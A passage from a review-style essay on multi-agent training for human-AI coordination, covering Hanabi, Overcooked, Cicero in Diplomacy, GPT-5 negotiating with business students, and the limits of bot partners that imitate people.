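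Ramesh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on about 6,000 situations from recorded games by OpenAI's o3. Another language model had rated the possible moves in each situation, and Qwen3-4B earned a higher reward for choosing a better-rated move. Although it never played a live game during training, its Hanabi score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3 when the software tracked what players could deduce from the hints, and from about 1.7 to 8.3 when the model tracked this itself.

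The training also raised groups' success rate from 61% to 73% in the number-guessing game that Riedl used to study synergy, and a second set of 200 games gave almost the same result. The model's mathematics scores barely changed, but it became better at following events through long texts. That may explain part of the gain, since each copy has to make sense of a growing record of guesses and feedback. The model learned from rated examples rather than by interacting with a partner, whether fixed or also learning.

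## Playing with people

A person might learn their partner's habits, get annoyed or walk out of a negotiation, while a bot built from records of human games does none of these. Researchers have tested agents with live partners in Overcooked, Diplomacy, business-school negotiations and Hanabi. Most of the agents trained by playing other agents were not language models, but their results show which kinds of training work when the partner is a person.

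### Cooking with strangers

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced the simplified version of Overcooked that most later work uses. Carroll, Shah and colleagues expected self-play to work less well in cooperative games, where a person's mistakes hurt the agent too. For example, the agent may try for 8 points, which requires a particular move from its partner, and get 1 point when the partner does something else.

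The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained networks to imitate these players. They then trained a new agent, which started with self-play and gradually switched to playing with one of the imitators. They kept a second imitator, trained on different games, for testing.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, and each person played with only one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitator scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Overall, it scored higher than the conventional self-play agent, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

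The self-play agents had learned conventions that people didn't share. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited there for soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in one direction for a given part of the job and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) got better results from fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a varied set of self-play agents. They used 32 partners, each saved untrained, halfway through training and fully trained. They then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with several types of agent, earning 10 cents for each dish delivered. People delivered more dishes with the fictitious co-play agent than with a self-play agent or one trained with an imitator (p < 0.001 for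 both).

The mix of skill levels turned out to be essential. The table shows average deliveries with three kinds of software partner:

| Test partner | Trained only with finished partners | Trained with partners at all three stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitator of people | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| Varied self-play agents | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Untrained agents | 1.0 | 8.6 |

Removing the early versions also hurt results with people, so training with 32 experts isn't enough, even though each may have its own conventions. People often stood still during these games, which skilled self-play agents seldom do, so an agent trained only with experts has little experience with a partner who stands still.

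The comparison may understate the value of human data, because Strouse and colleagues collected a third less per kitchen than Carroll and colleagues had. Still, it shows that agents can learn to work with people without human data if their training partners vary enough.

Two newer trials also support training with varied partners. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, sorted recorded play by many agents into K types of strategy and trained an agent to respond to each type. While it plays, the agent predicts its partner's next action under each type. It then updates the weight w it gives each type in two steps:

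w ← w × p^η, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

w ← (1 − α)w + α/K

Here p is the probability of the partner's action under that type, η sets the speed of learning and α is a small number. Suppose two types have equal weights, and the partner's action had a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. With η = 1, the first step changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. With α = 0.1, the second step changes them to 0.77 and 0.23. This keeps every weight above zero, so the agent can quickly shift weight to another type if the person changes strategy. When the researchers replaced a software partner halfway through a game, a version of the agent without the second step failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

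The researchers recruited 119 people, who each played a four-minute round with this agent and with two others trained with varied partners. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of the others. The researchers excluded inactive players, and judging from their statistics, about 86 people remained in this comparison.

In the other trial, Kang and colleagues tested the method that penalises training partners for entering certain situations. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one for each combination of seven training methods and five kitchens, without knowing which agent they were playing with. Agents trained with the new method scored highest in all five kitchens, caused the fewest collisions per delivery and got the best ratings for coordination.

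Cross-play had given a similar result. In the ring-shaped kitchen, conventional self-play agents scored 287 with themselves and 41 with agents from other training runs, while agents trained with the new method scored 333 and 316, respectively. But the researchers tuned the method for each kitchen, so it might do less well in one it hadn't been tuned for.

These experiments are good evidence that multi-agent training can teach coordination with people in one narrow task. However, the agents have learned only about their kitchens, and the task doesn't require them to talk.

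### Keeping self-play close to human play

Diplomacy is a board game that depends mostly on negotiation. Seven players represent European powers just before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate in private and then all submit their orders at once, and their promises are not binding. The powers start out roughly equal, so a player needs allies to get ahead.

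*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a program from Meta that plays the full game in English. Earlier programs trained by self-play had become superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people. Their moves didn't match what potential human allies expected, and people give little help to a player they don't understand or trust. The guarantee for self-play in two-player zero-sum games doesn't extend to the seven-player game.

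Cicero's planner therefore looks for moves that score well but also resemble human play. It maximises

U = u − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected score, π is Cicero's policy and τ is a policy that imitates people, given the board and the conversation so far. As in the formula for language drift, KL measures how far π is from τ, and λ sets the penalty for straying from human play. The best policy against given opponents is then

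π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the expected score of move a. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the planner chooses B 22% of the time, much as people do. With λ = 0.1 it chooses B 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 almost always. (Weis and colleagues' agents in the prisoner's dilemma used nearly the same formula, but with a prediction of their own behaviour in place of human play.)

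Cicero used this approach both to train its strategy by self-play and to plan moves during games. It gave the planned moves to a language model, which wrote messages to match them. The language model had learned to write by imitating human players' messages, not by self-play.

In 40 games of an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

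### Did Cicero win by talking?

The league results don't show how much of this success came from negotiation. To investigate this, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) first had seven copies of Cicero play each other (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*). In each of 180 games, only three copies could send messages. Depending on the game, they sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games.

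Players gained only 0.2 more supply centres with the most useful kind of message than with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), and 2.8 more as France than as Russia. This result doesn't show that Cicero's messages were useless with people. Copies of one program plan in the same way and can predict each other fairly well, so they may have less need to talk than people do.

The researchers then ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Before talking, people entered the orders they planned to give, and afterwards they entered their final orders. If Germany plans to move to the North Sea but moves to Sweden after England suggests it, the researchers count that as persuasion. They count a broken commitment if Germany agrees to move to Sweden and then attacks England in Norway.

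Cicero won nearly every game, even against top players. But people could reliably tell that it was an AI, and it was less persuasive and less deceptive than human players. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that it relied on its strategy more than on building alliances.

Their measures are fairly rough. The software that turned messages into planned moves scored 67 out of 100 for agreement with human annotators, and a broken commitment can be an honest change of plan rather than deception. Less deception is also hardly a fault in a partner, even if the best Diplomacy players are good at deception. Cicero shows that self-play can help produce an agent that does well among people if something keeps it close to human play, but it isn't evidence that self-play teaches a model to negotiate in words.

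### GPT-5 against business students

A general-purpose language model can already bargain well with people. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5 against students at the end of a negotiation course at a leading American business school, using cases from such courses. Each side had private information, and the two could exchange messages for up to six rounds.

In one case, a student played the seller of a property and GPT-5 played the buyer. Across 68 agreed deals, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the available gain and the students 39.7%. In about half of these games, GPT-5 had extra software that prompted it to keep track of what both sides wanted and plan its next moves. The software made no significant difference to GPT-5's share, and GPT-5 did significantly better than the students with or without it.

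The students never got to play the buyer, so part of GPT-5's advantage may have come from its role.

The other case was a job offer with seven issues, such as salary and location. Students who had just been coached on this kind of negotiation played either the recruiter or the candidate. GPT-5 always had the planning software. Across 40 deals, the students got 53.8% of the gain, which wasn't significantly different from an even split (p = 0.27). With so few deals, the students could still have had a real but modest advantage.

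Zhu and colleagues also measured how much value two negotiators create together, using a different job offer. They compared 23 pairs of students with pairs of copies of each model:

| Pair | Joint value, without planning software | Joint value, with planning software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 0.874 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |

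GPT-5's copies did significantly better than the students, while the other two models did significantly worse without the software and about equally well with it. These are self-play scores, so they don't show that a student paired with GPT-5 would also create more value than two students would. Poor arithmetic may partly explain GPT-4.1's results. In games between models, it calculated the value of deals correctly only about 5% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.

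A bad reputation with the students would also have had few consequences for GPT-5. In *PieArena*'s games between different models, the models that took a larger share than their opponents tended to get lower reputation scores. That could matter to a company that wants to deal with the same supplier next year.

The researchers used GPT-5 as OpenAI released it, with no further training. OpenAI may have trained it with other agents, but the experiment can't show whether that helped. The small models that learned to haggle by reinforcement learning might do even better, since some of them beat newer versions of GPT-5 in negotiations with other models. But nobody has reported testing those small models with people, and a tactic that works on a compliant model may annoy a person.

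### What people read into a hint

In Hanabi, a hint names a colour or a number and points to all the matching cards in a partner's hand. Experienced players also ask why their partner chose that hint at that moment. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, found a way to detect this extra meaning in records of games. They define

convention gap = predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

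where a failure is a played card that doesn't fit on the table. The prediction uses only what the hints literally say and which cards the player can see.

Suppose hints have told you that a card is red or blue and is a 2, 3, 4 or 5. After you subtract the copies you can see, eight cards fit this description. The next cards needed are the red 2 and the blue 4, which account for three of the eight. The literal prediction is therefore that the card will fail with probability 5/8. If people play many cards like this and fail much less often, their partners' choices of hints must have carried more information than the hints' literal content. (This assumes a fair shuffle and no information from outside the game.)

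Fukushima and colleagues computed the gap for two-player games between people, between people and three programs, and between programs:

| Whose plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People, with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| People, with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| People, with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
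| Rule-based programs, with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

Outer gives hints that add information. Intentional chooses hints to prompt a particular action from the person, and Full also interprets the person's hints as meant this way. Judging by the literal content of the hints, people took similar risks with all three programs, but they failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Outer and Full had a larger gap between the risk they took and how often they failed when they played with Full.

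A large gap doesn't prove that the person playing the card worked out what the partner meant, because someone who plays any card a hint points to will do well with a partner who points only to playable cards. But there is other evidence that people do more than follow the literal odds. When people played with people, the card that looked safest from the literal content of the hints would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the card they chose failed 5.3%.

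People may also read signals that aren't there. When they played a card that no hint had pointed to, they failed 22% of the time with a human partner, compared with the 69% predicted from the literal odds. With the three programs, they failed 84% of the time, more than the predicted 72%, perhaps because they expected the programs to follow a human convention.

The rule-based programs have almost no gap mainly because they take so few risks. In 82% of their plays, the card was certain to fit. But programs can learn to go beyond the literal content of hints. Off-belief learning trains an agent in levels. The first level interprets hints almost literally, and each later level learns to interpret them as if the level below had given them. The gap rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth, while failures fell from 6.3% to 2.4%. So training with other agents can teach an agent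 to use implicit meaning, but the agents may settle on meanings that people don't share.

The human pairs played on a website whose community publishes a system of conventions, so they probably rely on conventions more than casual players do. Two enthusiasts also supplied 53% of the human plays in the games with programs. Giving each person equal weight lowers the average gap in those games only slightly, from 16.4 points to 14.6. None of the programs in these comparisons was a language model.

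### Feeling understood

People can also feel that an agent understands them even when this doesn't improve the team's performance. Shao Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* by having people work with a language model agent on a real-time task in a shared workspace. "Mutual theory of mind" means that the person and the agent each try to understand the other.

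Giving the agent the ability to infer its partner's thinking didn't significantly change the team's performance, but it made people feel that they and the agent understood each other better. Letting both sides send messages lowered performance, and most participants thought that messaging added to their work. In a fast task, reading the agent's inferences may take more time than they save.

People's opinions of the agents did not fully match team performance in the Overcooked trials either. Strouse and colleagues found that people preferred agents trained with a human imitator to agents trained in a group that all learned together, although teams with either kind of agent delivered about the same number of dishes. In the trial by Li and colleagues, teams with the new agent scored higher than teams with either of its two rivals, but people rated the new agent significantly higher than only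 one of those rivals for trust and smooth teamwork.

It is useful for an agent to be a partner people like, because they may stop using one that frustrates them. But people feeling understood by an agent isn't evidence that it has functional theory of mind unless it also makes better choices.

### Bots in place of people

Few studies that train language models with other agents test them with live human partners. Apart from the crowd-worker trial in Deal or No Deal and ten games of Werewolf, the experiments on such models discussed so far used other models as partners. Cost is only part of the reason. Strouse and colleagues paid their 114 participants about $11 each on average, or roughly $1,200 in total. Researchers also have to build an interface, get ethical approval and deal with participants who lose interest.

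Bots that imitate people are a reasonable way to choose which agents to test with real people. Strouse and colleagues used one this way, and the agent that did best with the bot also did best with people. Kang and colleagues' method came first in every kitchen, both with bots that imitate people and with real people. Bots can also play far more games than people can, as the Hanabi bots did with the coding agents' programs.

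But imitators reproduce only part of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared human players with imitators in three Overcooked kitchens by the share of the cooking and delivering each player did. People varied in ways that the imitators didn't. An agent could therefore do well with every available imitator and still fail with a person who, for example, prefers to leave all the deliveries to their partner.

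The imitators also don't learn during a game. Carroll and colleagues found that their human-aware agent had a smaller advantage over self-play agents when playing with real people than with the imitator, and suggest that this is because people adapted to the self-play agents. In a cramped kitchen, for instance, people could learn which path the agent always took and keep out of its way. The imitators sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, so the researchers programmed them to make a random move after three steps in one place.

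In Overcooked, these faults mostly affected how large an agent's advantage appeared to be. In negotiation, tests with a bot built from human data were wrong about whether training helped at all. Lewis and colleagues' reinforcement learning raised their model's score against a network that imitated people but lowered it with actual people.
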